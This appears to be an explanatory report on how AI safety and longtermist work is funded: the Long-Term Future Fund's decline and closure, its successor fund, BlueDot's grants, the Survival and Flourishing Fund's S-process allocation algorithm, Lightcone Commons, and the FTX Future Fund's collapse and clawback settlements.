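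EA Funds says the LTFF has made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Grants usually ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, though one researcher got $1,500 to rent computer chips. Manifund found only 700 grants, worth $30.6 million, in the public database. Part of the gap arose because, between January 2022 and March 2024, 65 grantees who received about $1.9 million in total asked the fund not to publish their grants.

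Some recipients went on to bigger projects. In February 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to Austin Chen and two co-founders for four months' work on Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. Chen later founded Manifund. Linchuan Zhang, who investigated the grant, had doubts about it at first and later felt very good about it, but by June 2023 was again unsure how much it had achieved. The fund was also the first significant backer of Robert Miles, whose videos explaining AI safety typically get 100,000 to 200,000 views. It gave him $39,000 in 2019 and $121,575 in the year to March 2024.

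The LTFF gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022. It deserves less credit for this programme, because Open Philanthropy had supported MATS since November 2021 and gave just over $1 million for its second cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

The value of the research is harder to judge. For two years the fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months, and Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding human-readable concepts inside a language model. Anthropic published similar work around the same time. Zhang, who is not a specialist, counted the two together among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior safety researcher who saw a draft of Zhang's note strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's results were much more valuable and that the independent results had settled few questions.

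### Separation from Open Philanthropy

The fund grew quickly. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and paid out $12.16 million in the 16 months from January 2022. Much of the growth depended on Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and covered EA Funds' entire operations budget. The LTFF's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds.

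After the FTX Future Fund, another large donor, shut down, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy wanted more distance from each other. In 2023, EA Funds hoped that small projects would rely less on a single funder and that people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, had met fund managers who thought they should defer to Open Philanthropy more than its own grantmaker thought necessary. Bergal agreed to step down as chair. Instead of a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. It would not match gifts from very large donors, because the fund might then come to depend on them instead.

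Independence left the LTFF short of money. Parikh thought it could spend $1 million a month on good projects, but the public was giving about $120,000 a month. Donors used up the whole match, so they must have given at least $1.75 million, more than twice what they would have given in six months at that rate. The managers still had to be stricter. They approved 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, but only 19% over the next 11 months, when they paid out $5.36 million.

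### Why the grants dried up

The LTFF made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, worth around $5 million to $6 million by Manifund's estimate. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1,156,340. EA Funds' separate payout chart shows the same number and total for that year, so gaps in the database do not explain the fall.

A lack of money is not a convincing explanation either. When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, more than three times what it had paid out in 2025. Some of that money may have come in late, but a fund short of cash would not normally finish with so much.

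The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lacked people to make decisions. At the start of 2025, its managers stopped deciding on applications as they arrived and returned to fixed rounds. The fund said this would help focus its "limited evaluator attention", and expected to defer most of the promising applications it already had. EA Funds as a whole had two full-time employees. CEA later described the LTFF as one of three funds in "maintenance mode pending leadership hires". Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long and that the funds had done too little fundraising.

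The merger with CEA made the delays worse. EA Funds stopped processing new grants in June and July 2025 while it changed legal entity, and held anything submitted after 9 May until August at the earliest. When payments resumed, the LTFF put registered charities first "for operational reasons", and EA Funds warned individuals to allow extra time. Supporting individuals had always been central to the fund's work, so this rule disrupted it more than it would have disrupted a fund that mainly supports established charities.

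In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, written in late 2024, one of the fund's managers welcomed the courses and fellowships that now helped people into the field, and expected to make fewer grants to beginners. But more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the LTFF for money afterwards, many with strong proposals. The manager estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work and that the fund needed well over $1 million each year, but the 2025 total was barely above that amount.

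### The closure

Fund managers had seriously discussed closing the fund as early as January 2022, with the idea that another organisation would take over the small grants. Most of the proposed replacements never appeared. By August 2026, Parikh thought the field had changed enough to close the fund. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he wrote that few others had funded AI safety in 2017, but several now made large numbers of grants for technical research, policy and career changes. He and his colleagues also had other work they thought would do more good. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, the new joint grant round.

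Parikh's other reason was the difficulty of making some grants through CEA. Most LTFF grants caused it no trouble, but many of those he was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to policy. These took a lot of legal effort and created risks for CEA, and some could have harmed its reputation or that of effective altruism. Over time he came to consider only grants that CEA could comfortably handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable, but said "it just isn't the trade I want to make".

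He called this a matter of preference rather than a problem for the fund's successor. That seems too generous, because the new fund can make the same kinds of grants under the same charity, and changing the managers does not remove the legal work. CEA is trying to streamline its procedures, and the successor's speed will depend a good deal on whether CEA succeeds.

Parikh and CEA also disagree about who should choose grants. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with research and with building organisations, which makes it hard for them to back good but unfashionable ideas. Watine thinks a fund needs full-time leaders to plan, find applicants and win donors' trust. His main example is the Animal Welfare Fund, which went from raising about $3 million a year to about $10 million in a little over a year under a full-time head. This is good evidence about fundraising but weaker evidence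 about whether full-time managers choose better projects, which was Parikh's concern. The LTFF's last years also suggest that grantmakers' good judgement is of limited use to applicants if they can't get an answer.

The managers split the remaining money, setting aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start the new fund. Habryka was on both sides of the larger transfer, as an LTFF manager and as the founder of Lightcone Commons, so Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees. One reader of the announcement welcomed the waiver but pointed out that fees were the lesser problem. In such a small field, many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of the people who award the money.

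### The Transformative AI Fund

The LTFF's successor has a new name, the Transformative AI Fund, because Parikh did not want new managers to inherit a reputation that others had earned. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, runs it full-time, and Parikh advises him. The fund covers technical safety and AI governance, with a small share for subjects such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Unlike the LTFF, it will support work on biological or nuclear risks only where they involve AI.

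The fund accepts applications year-round. Its grants will usually start at about $10,000, and Lundin expects few above $300,000 and none above about $1 million for now. He has promised quarterly public reports, including explanations of why the fund chose particular projects. The LTFF had published no such account of grants made after March 2024.

The new fund is still small. Its $0.9 million would pay for six grants of $150,000 or 90 of $10,000. Manifund estimates $4 million in giving for 2026, but this is mostly the LTFF's leftover money, and around $2 million of that also counts towards the total for Lightcone Commons. By 1 November the fund had not published any of its own grants. It quoted a response time of six to eight weeks and warned that applicants might wait longer.

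### Other sources of small grants

BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, answers much faster. Its rapid grants of up to $20,000 need a 15-minute application and take five days on average. Its career transition grants, for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, go up to $200,000 and take about 12 days. By 1 November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year, which is more grants than the LTFF made in nine years. The average of about $7,200 is misleading because the two programmes' grants differ so much in size.

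| Programme | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16m | $37,200 |
| LTFF, 2025 | 20 | $1.16m | $57,800 |
| BlueDot rapid grants, to 1 November 2026 | 1,181 | $3.50m | $3,000 |
| BlueDot career transition grants, to 1 November 2026 | 95 | $5.65m | $59,500 |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 round | 33 | $1.00m | $30,300 |

BlueDot also offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new organisations, but publishes no totals for them.

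The growth of BlueDot's grants partly undoes the separation of 2023. Applicants get different judges, but much of the money comes from Coefficient, the funder that the LTFF had tried to become independent of. Coefficient's $25.6 million grant makes up more than a third of the $71 million that BlueDot has raised, according to its chief executive. In September 2026 Coefficient also transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot, with a further grant to support it.

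Many people still want small grants. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received applications from 581 projects for a round that closed in July 2026, which Anton Makiievskyi funded with $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and 33 received money, about 6% of applicants. Grantmaking.ai has not announced a second round. Many of the other applicants may have found funding elsewhere, since people often apply to several funders, but the reviewers saw more good projects than $1 million could cover.

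Independent researchers who need support year after year may have lost the most. The LTFF paid Turner and Smith repeatedly, and in 2023 it agreed to cover half of the theorist Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years. BlueDot's largest programme is for people changing careers, and the Transformative AI Fund mainly seeks new projects. Lightcone Commons does accept individuals and took over most of the LTFF's pending applications.

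### What is left for small donors

Small donors had two main public funds for this kind of work, and both are closing. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund has granted more than $3.5 million since its launch in August 2022, for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. The $1.5 million it raised in 2025 paid for six grants. Longview directed more than $75 million in total that year, so the public fund made up about 2% of that. In explaining the closure, Longview said that running such a fund well takes sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors.

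Longview suggested that its donors try the Risks and Resilience Fund at Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income and runs a donation platform. But since 2023 that fund had simply divided its money between the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund. Gifts that arrived before October 2026 will still go to those two funds' final grant rounds. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), its researchers approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy. If that fund passes, it will probably get part of the money given since October. The rest will be held until evaluations in early 2027, in which the Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part.

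Until then, small donors have no AI safety fund that Giving What We Can has evaluated and recommends. They can give to the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which Giving What We Can lists but does not recommend. Longview's private funds are not open to them, and Lightcone Commons looks for donors who might distribute at least $50,000 in a round. A donor with a few hundred dollars can still give through Manifund.

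## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: grants divided by an algorithm

Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and invested early in Anthropic, gives away tens of millions of dollars a year without keeping a large permanent staff of grantmakers. Since 2019 he has given much of this money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). For each round, SFF recruits a small group of people part-time and asks them how much good each applicant could do with more money. An algorithm turns their answers into a list of proposed grants. SFF calls these people recommenders because Tallinn provides the money and makes the final decision.

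The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that its method for calculating grants is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than projects that excite everyone. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) similarly leaned towards projects that excited one of them and left the others neutral.

### How the S-process works

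The method is called the S-process, for "simulation process". Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good one more dollar would do at every size of grant. Economists call this curve a marginal value function. The recommender chooses the value of the first dollar, the grant size at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The curve normally slopes downwards, because the first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the tenth $50,000 might pay for a better office.

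The algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). On each turn, one recommender's next portion goes wherever that person's curves give it the highest value. Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender allocate another dollar. His curves determine how much each recommender has to spend. Everyone can revise their curves after discussing them.

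Suppose Tallinn has $200,000 to give and trusts two recommenders, Ann and Ben, equally. Three applicants each want $100,000. Ann and Ben each score how much good each applicant would do with its first $50,000 and with its second $50,000.

| Applicant | Ann's scores (first, second $50,000) | Ben's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | 7, 6 | 8, 7 | 7.5, 6.5 |
| Policy group | 5, 4 | 9, 6 | 7, 5 |
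| Unusual theory project | 9, 8 | 0, 0 | 4.5, 4 |

Ann goes first and puts $50,000 into the theory project, which she scores at 9. Ben puts $50,000 into the policy group. On her second turn, Ann puts another $50,000 into the theory project, which she scores at 8, because she scores the first $50,000 for the course at 7. Ben then puts $50,000 into the course, his best remaining choice. The theory project ends up with $100,000 and the other two with $50,000 each. The result would be the same if Ben went first.

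A committee that averaged the scores would choose the four highest averages in the last column. Those all belong to the course and the policy group, so the theory project would get nothing. The S-process gives that project the largest grant, even though half the recommenders think the project is worthless.

If Tallinn trusted Ben more and gave him three turns to Ann's one, the theory project would get $50,000 and the course $100,000. Ben's score of zero does not stop Ann from funding the theory project, however. If he thought the project was dangerous, he would have to persuade Ann to lower her scores or Tallinn to overrule her.

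Taking turns also rewards bluffing. Suppose Ann really values the first $50,000 for the course at 10. If she enters 10, she spends her first turn on the course and has only one left for the theory project. Ben uses his second turn to complete the course's funding. If she enters 7 instead, Ben pays for the start of the course and she can spend both turns on the theory project. The grants are then worth 32 in total by her true scores, compared with 30 if she is honest.

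In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits SFF with unusual success at getting people not to game the system and at shutting out those who try. He writes a widely read newsletter about AI and has been an SFF recommender several times. If he is right, this success depends mostly on trust within a small group, and it may be harder to maintain as more people and money come in.

The 2025 round gives some idea of how often one person's enthusiasm matters. SFF added a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves with equal weight, so its choices resemble a committee's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants, and the simulated recommender gave nothing to 57 of them. The 57 figure exaggerates the difference from a committee, because the simulated recommender had only $3.58 million to allocate and others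 may already have funded what it would have chosen.

Even so, 30 of the 88 grants relied entirely on recommenders from one of the round's three tracks. The $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, whose organisers had struggled to raise much smaller sums from the public, came from a track with only three recommenders. The same track also supplied $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligent AI.

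### Speculation Grants

A round takes months, so SFF also gives selected people budgets to make quick grants, called Speculation Grants, before the round ends. If the recommenders later support the same project, the early payment counts towards the amount they recommend.

For most applicants, the Speculation Grant is also the way into the main round. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had received one. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Recommenders can also add applications by "whitelisting" them, but rarely do. The people who award Speculation Grants therefore do much of the sorting before the algorithm runs, and an applicant who appeals to none of them is unlikely to benefit from someone like Ann.

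In 2025, 82 of the 88 grants went to projects that already had a Speculation Grant, often a small one. PIBBSS, a research organisation that draws on the study of biological and social systems, got $20,000 early and was later recommended for $1.01 million. SecureBio, which works to prevent engineered pandemics, also got $20,000 and was later recommended for $754,000.

Seven organisations received early grants that were larger than the recommenders wanted, by $590,000 in total. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $235,000 early, but the recommenders wanted it to get only $85,000. The Center for AI Safety received $433,911 against a recommendation of $289,000. SFF counted the excess as extra spending. This was small compared with the roughly $7.7 million of Speculation Grants that went to organisations on the final list, but a full count of the excess would also include early grants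 to projects that the recommenders later turned down. Longterm Wiki gives the programme's 2025 budget as $16 million.

### What the rounds have funded

SFF publishes an estimate before each round and a total afterwards. The table adds up the rounds listed in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* by year. The final 2025 total comes from that round's own announcement, and the last figure comes from Manifund.

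| Year | SFF's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $1m–2m | $2.0m |
| 2020 | $3.3m–4.5m | $5.4m |
| 2021 | $17m–22m | $19.4m |
| 2022 | $13m–18m | $18.1m |
| 2023 | $19m–31m | $42.3m |
| 2024 | $6m–19m | $24.0m |
| 2025 | $10m–20m | $34.9m |
| 2026 | $20m–40m | about $64m |

The totals up to 2025 come to about $146 million. Of the 12 rounds in those years, nine exceeded the top of the estimate, though three only barely. Unlike the $200,000 in the example, the real budget is evidently not fixed, and Tallinn can give more when the recommenders find more that he likes. Growth has been uneven. The 2023 total was higher than the 2025 total, but it included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate round that Lightcone Infrastructure ran with Tallinn as its main funder.

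SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, an average of about $390,000 per grant. Grants ranged from $15,950 for the Millennium Project to just over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculated that about 86% of the money went to work on AI and 7% to biosecurity. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity and mathematics. Tallinn's giving has also supported a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

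Scott Alexander, who based his case for part-time judges on SFF, was one of its recommenders in 2024. He thought METR, MATS, Palisade, Tarbell and Apollo Research could each use another $10 million. In its 2025 round, SFF recommended about $2.8 million in total for the first four and listed nothing for Apollo. SFF's experience therefore supports his case for part-time judges better than his case for grants of that size.

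In 2025 SFF also introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn adds a set amount for each dollar a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants that agreed to take some of their funding this way, because their grants would bring in outside money. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the year's recommendations.

The benefit of matching is hard to measure, because some donors would have given anyway. Of MIRI's $1.61 million, $1.39 million was a matching pledge. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, including a matching pledge of $719,000. FAR.AI had named SFF as one of five funders behind the more than $30 million it advertised, but even with the full match, SFF's share would be about 3% of that total.

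SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of amounts the recommenders supported beyond what Tallinn was giving. Other donors could use the recommenders' judgements without running a round themselves.

### Who decides

The S-process uses a formula, but the donor, Tallinn, still exercises judgement at several points. The weight he gives each recommender probably has the largest effect.

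In 2025 the Main Track had six recommenders, and the Fairness and Freedom Tracks had three each. Applicants could ask the smaller tracks to consider them, and anyone with a Speculation Grant was eligible in all three tracks. SFF expected the recommenders in each of the smaller tracks to allocate $2 million to $4 million.

| Track | Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
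| Main | 6 | $6m–12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2m–4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2m–4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |

A Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much on average as a Fairness recommender. The algorithm does not assess which recommenders have better judgement, so most of this difference must come from Tallinn's curves. The Freedom recommenders also directed money outside their own subject. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the recommenders combined, and SFF acknowledged that people had crossed between tracks so often that the labels meant less than usual.

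Tallinn can also change the results. In the 2025 round, SFF let him make final adjustments to the amounts and warned that he might not complete grants that were awkward or slow to arrange. According to SFF's 2022 announcement, funders may also make grants the process did not endorse. A recommendation is therefore strong evidence that money is coming, but an applicant would be unwise to hire staff before it arrives.

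Still, the recommenders have real influence. Tallinn would need a lot of time to form his own view of all 88 grants and the unsuccessful applications. If he mostly accepts a trusted recommender's proposals, that person's taste can determine whether a small organisation survives. Habryka, who has worked on SFF's software, says Tallinn recruits people he respects who see the world differently, then gives them a lot of freedom.

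Three of the 12 recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, including one of the three in the Freedom Track, so outsiders can only partly check who the recommenders are. The other two in that track, Mowshowitz and the technology ethicist Nell Watson, also served in it in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Irene Solaiman served in the Fairness Track both years. Returning recommenders know the applicants better, but their preferences can shape the field for several years.

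Some recommenders lead organisations that SFF funds. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, were both recommenders in the Main Track in 2025. Only $46,000 of MIRI's money came from that track, so they can't have directed much to their own employer. The harder problem is that recommenders who discuss applications for months may favour one another's projects, and readers can't tell from the published totals by track whether that happened.

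Tallinn sometimes shares the funding with a second donor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, joined him in late 2023. The 2026 application announcement named only Tallinn as a funder, but Dustin Moskovitz is providing $29 million of that year's main round. Without his contribution, Manifund's total of $64 million would fall to about $35 million, which is within SFF's estimate and close to what Tallinn gave the year before. Moskovitz's money therefore appears to account for most of the increase in 2026.

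That money makes up about 45% of the total and comes from one of Coefficient Giving's main backers. SFF has been one of the main alternatives for groups that Coefficient rejects. Different people still assess these groups at SFF, which matters if Coefficient's staff have misjudged their work. But the groups are now less protected if Moskovitz loses interest in AI safety or in a particular kind of organisation.

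### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Habryka opened a version of the S-process to many more donors. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had helped develop SFF's software with Andrew Critch and others. In 2023, it had also tried a faster grant round of its own, called Lightspeed Grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes an application meant to take an hour or two and a panel of about five evaluators.

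Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes the new system. The recommenders, now called evaluators, each write a funding order, a ranked list of how they would spend money if they were the only donor. An entry can have a limit, such as $100,000 for one project before the next $50,000 goes to another. Donors also write funding orders, which can include projects, evaluators or both. A donor with little time can choose an evaluator they trust and have their money allocated according to that evaluator's funding order.

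When several donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to the total each is giving. Suppose one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million. If both want a project to get $100,000, the larger donor pays about $67,000 and the smaller about $33,000. If the smaller donor wants it to get $150,000, that donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

An early investor in a good company gets more shares for the money, but an early donor to a good charity may only save other donors the expense, so everyone would like someone else to pay first. Proportional sharing addresses this problem by reducing what a donor has to pay after admitting to wanting a project, because the others who want it must contribute as well. A donor may still be tempted, as Ann was, to leave a project off the list and hope that others fund it. By default, all donors and evaluators can see the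 evaluators' funding orders, which makes this easier to notice but also easier to plan.

At the end of a round, if any donor changes a budget or a list, all the others can change theirs. The round closes only when everyone approves. If the changes keep repeating in a cycle, Habryka can negotiate a compromise or remove a donor. Donors then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds. SFF warns that some recommendations might never become grants, but its warning includes no such penalty.

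Lightcone has dropped several of SFF's rules as well:

- Applicants do not need a Speculation Grant, and evaluators can recommend people who never applied.
- Evaluators need not attend meetings or read every application.
- Matching pledges get no boost from the algorithm.
- There are no separate tracks.

Removing the Speculation Grant requirement opens the process to more applicants, but Lightcone's staff still rate each application from one to five stars before evaluators see it. Evaluators don't have to read every application, and with a large pool they may look mainly at those the staff rated highly. No donor or evaluator can block another's grant, so if Ben thinks Ann's theory project is dangerous, he can again only argue against it.

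Donors pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. On $20 million in grants, Lightcone would receive $600,000 and the evaluators up to $400,000. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000 for a round. Habryka says the work takes at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and then at least 20 to 30 hours a round, and that many evaluators will spend much longer. The pay may attract people whom a foundation couldn't hire. But it rises with the amount donors entrust to an evaluator, which in the short run may depend more on persuasive writing than on good results.

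Mowshowitz, an evaluator, worries that the platform could damage his and his colleagues' "epistemic environment", presumably because people are less frank with someone who might get them a grant. He says he is less worried now because his work for SFF has not had this effect.

The first list of evaluators also included Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, Caleb Parikh and Habryka. All of them help run organisations that raise or distribute money in this field. Parikh headed both the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million each, so he was advising other donors while representing two of them. SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, and Lightcone now hosts the rounds in which its competitors for donations apply.

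Tallinn promised $10 million for the first round if others matched it. At the launch, other donors had tentatively offered about $14 million, including around $5 million from Moskovitz, which would make the total about $24 million. Habryka expected the round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Lightcone Commons had decided its grants by November 2026. Manifund's estimate of the platform's giving in 2026 is much higher, at $45 million. The second round's recommendations are not due until January 2027, so either donors added much more money to the first round after July or Manifund's figure includes later grants.

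## The FTX Future Fund: what happened when a major donor collapsed

The FTX Future Fund, one of Lightcone Infrastructure's largest funders, collapsed in November 2022, less than nine months after it opened. Habryka learned from this how much a charity can suffer when a donor fails. Lightcone Commons, which he runs, bars donors who promise money and then don't pay.

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation. Its money came mainly from Bankman-Fried, a supporter of effective altruism who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. At launch, its team was Nick Beckstead (chief executive), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. They planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought they could give up to $1 billion, according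 to the launch text quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). They aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects and were interested in safe AI and preventing catastrophic pandemics, among other areas. They especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Three ways to give quickly

The Future Fund's team treated 2022 as an experiment in giving away a lot of money with few staff. Its boldest test was regranting, which meant giving budgets to part-time grantmakers. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* explains that these grantmakers might hear about excellent opportunities that large funders miss. The program began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Regrantors proposed grants, and the fund's staff checked each one for possible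 harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours.

The fund paid regrantors according to how many grants they made and how good the grants were. It did not publish their names. Supporters of this policy thought applicants would otherwise swamp and flatter the regrantors, but the secrecy also made it harder for people without connections to know whom to approach.

The team also held an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and made some grants on its own initiative. These were the results by mid-June 2022, with sums rounded.

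| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | $11m (60 grants) |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | $5m (15 grants) |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73m | $5m (1 grant) |
| All | 262 | $132m | $20m (76 grants) |

AI received about 15% of the money, or $20 million, in under four months. That was a lot for the field at the time, and more than the Long-Term Future Fund paid out for all causes in the 16 months from January 2022. Regrantors gave AI about a third of their money, while the staff gave it only 7%, so the fund's support for AI safety depended heavily on people outside the organisation.

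*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in December 2022, cited a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. That total almost certainly includes the $500 million that FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021. Without it, about $30 million is left for the other organisations, which is much closer to the fund's own figures.

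### Bankruptcy and a shortage of money

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company couldn't pay them. The run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). Bankman-Fried had been spending customers' money on investments and political donations. He is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

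The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). The team said in a statement that it could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded it (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

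The fund had promised many grants that it would now probably never pay. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some researchers at leading universities were left without money they had counted on. Others had received their grants and were trying to repay them before a court could order them to.

Other donors replaced part of the lost money. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the related Lightspeed Grants together gave more than twice as much in 2023 as SFF gave in 2022. These totals cover all causes and don't show how much went to former FTX grantees.

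Applicants for small grants still faced higher standards. The Long-Term Future Fund's approval rate roughly halved after April 2023, though its separation from Open Philanthropy that year also contributed.

### Why a charity may have to return a gift

When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, administrators take control of what remains, known as the estate, and use it to repay the people the company owes. They can also sue to recover some of the money the company paid out before the bankruptcy, which is called clawback.

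Federal law gives two main grounds for reclaiming a bankrupt company's gift. The first is that the company made it with intent to defraud its creditors. The second is that the company, whatever its intent, was insolvent when it made the gift and got less than fair value in return. A charity gives a donor nothing that creditors could sell, so almost any gift from an insolvent company meets the second test. A charity that accepted the gift in good faith can keep it only to the extent that it gave the company something of value in exchange.

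FTX's customers got nothing for the gifts made with their deposits, and without clawback the owners of a failing company could give its last assets to their favourite causes. Clawback can still seem harsh to a charity that has spent the money as the donor asked. A 1998 law protects ordinary gifts from individuals, within limits, but it doesn't cover gifts from companies or gifts made to defraud creditors.

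Bankruptcy law allowed FTX's administrators to seek the return of payments made in the two years before the filing, which included everything the Future Fund had ever paid. They had until November 2024, two years after the filing, to bring claims.

Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is a small recipient's account of that wait. The author had received a grant to find and train research analysts. It was paid more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, so it fell outside the period when clawback is easiest, but well within the two-year limit. The author got one email that was supposedly from the estate, but ignored it because it looked like a scam. No other email came before the deadline.

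The estate had little reason to pursue people who had received small grants, because its senior lawyers charged about $2,000 an hour. By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000, worth about $2 million in total. The 41 grants and investments of $500,000 or more came to $109 million.

Effective Ventures was one of the large recipients. At the time, the charity housed EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism and part of Longview Philanthropy's work. Its American and British arms paid the estate $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Most of this came from the American arm. A commenter who had read the court papers noted in *habryka's quick takes* that it had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. The settlement did not include those gifts, which were too old for the two-year rule.

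BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, also returned all its FTX money in a settlement. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts many donor-advised funds, settled in October 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024), that deal and a separate one with Evolve Bank together brought in about $21 million. Evolve paid $12.77 million, so the foundation must have paid roughly $8 million.

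### Three AI safety organisations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, had the easiest choice because it had spent little of the $1.25 million it received in 2022, and other supporters were happy to replace the money. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required, and ARC set the full amount aside. It acknowledged that the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent their grants and had few other donors. ARC returned the money in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs.

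Lightcone, one of those groups, had received about $4 million between March and October 2022 for its Berkeley offices, LessWrong and a related forum for alignment research. It had spent almost all of this by the time FTX failed, and it ran out of money in early 2023. Habryka tried to raise money to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined to contribute.

When the estate wrote to Lightcone in 2023, Habryka did not answer at first. He was interviewing lawyers, and they all told him to wait, which he later thought was probably bad advice. Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000, most of what it had left. The estate refused and sued for about $5 million, including a $1 million property deposit that Lightcone said it had never owned. The suit also named the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that lent Lightcone its legal status as its fiscal sponsor.

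Lightcone paid $1.7 million to settle. It also spent about 15% of its FTX money on legal fees, according to *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka, 2024). That would be roughly $600,000, so a $4 million grant was worth about $1.7 million in the end, before counting the time Habryka spent on the case.

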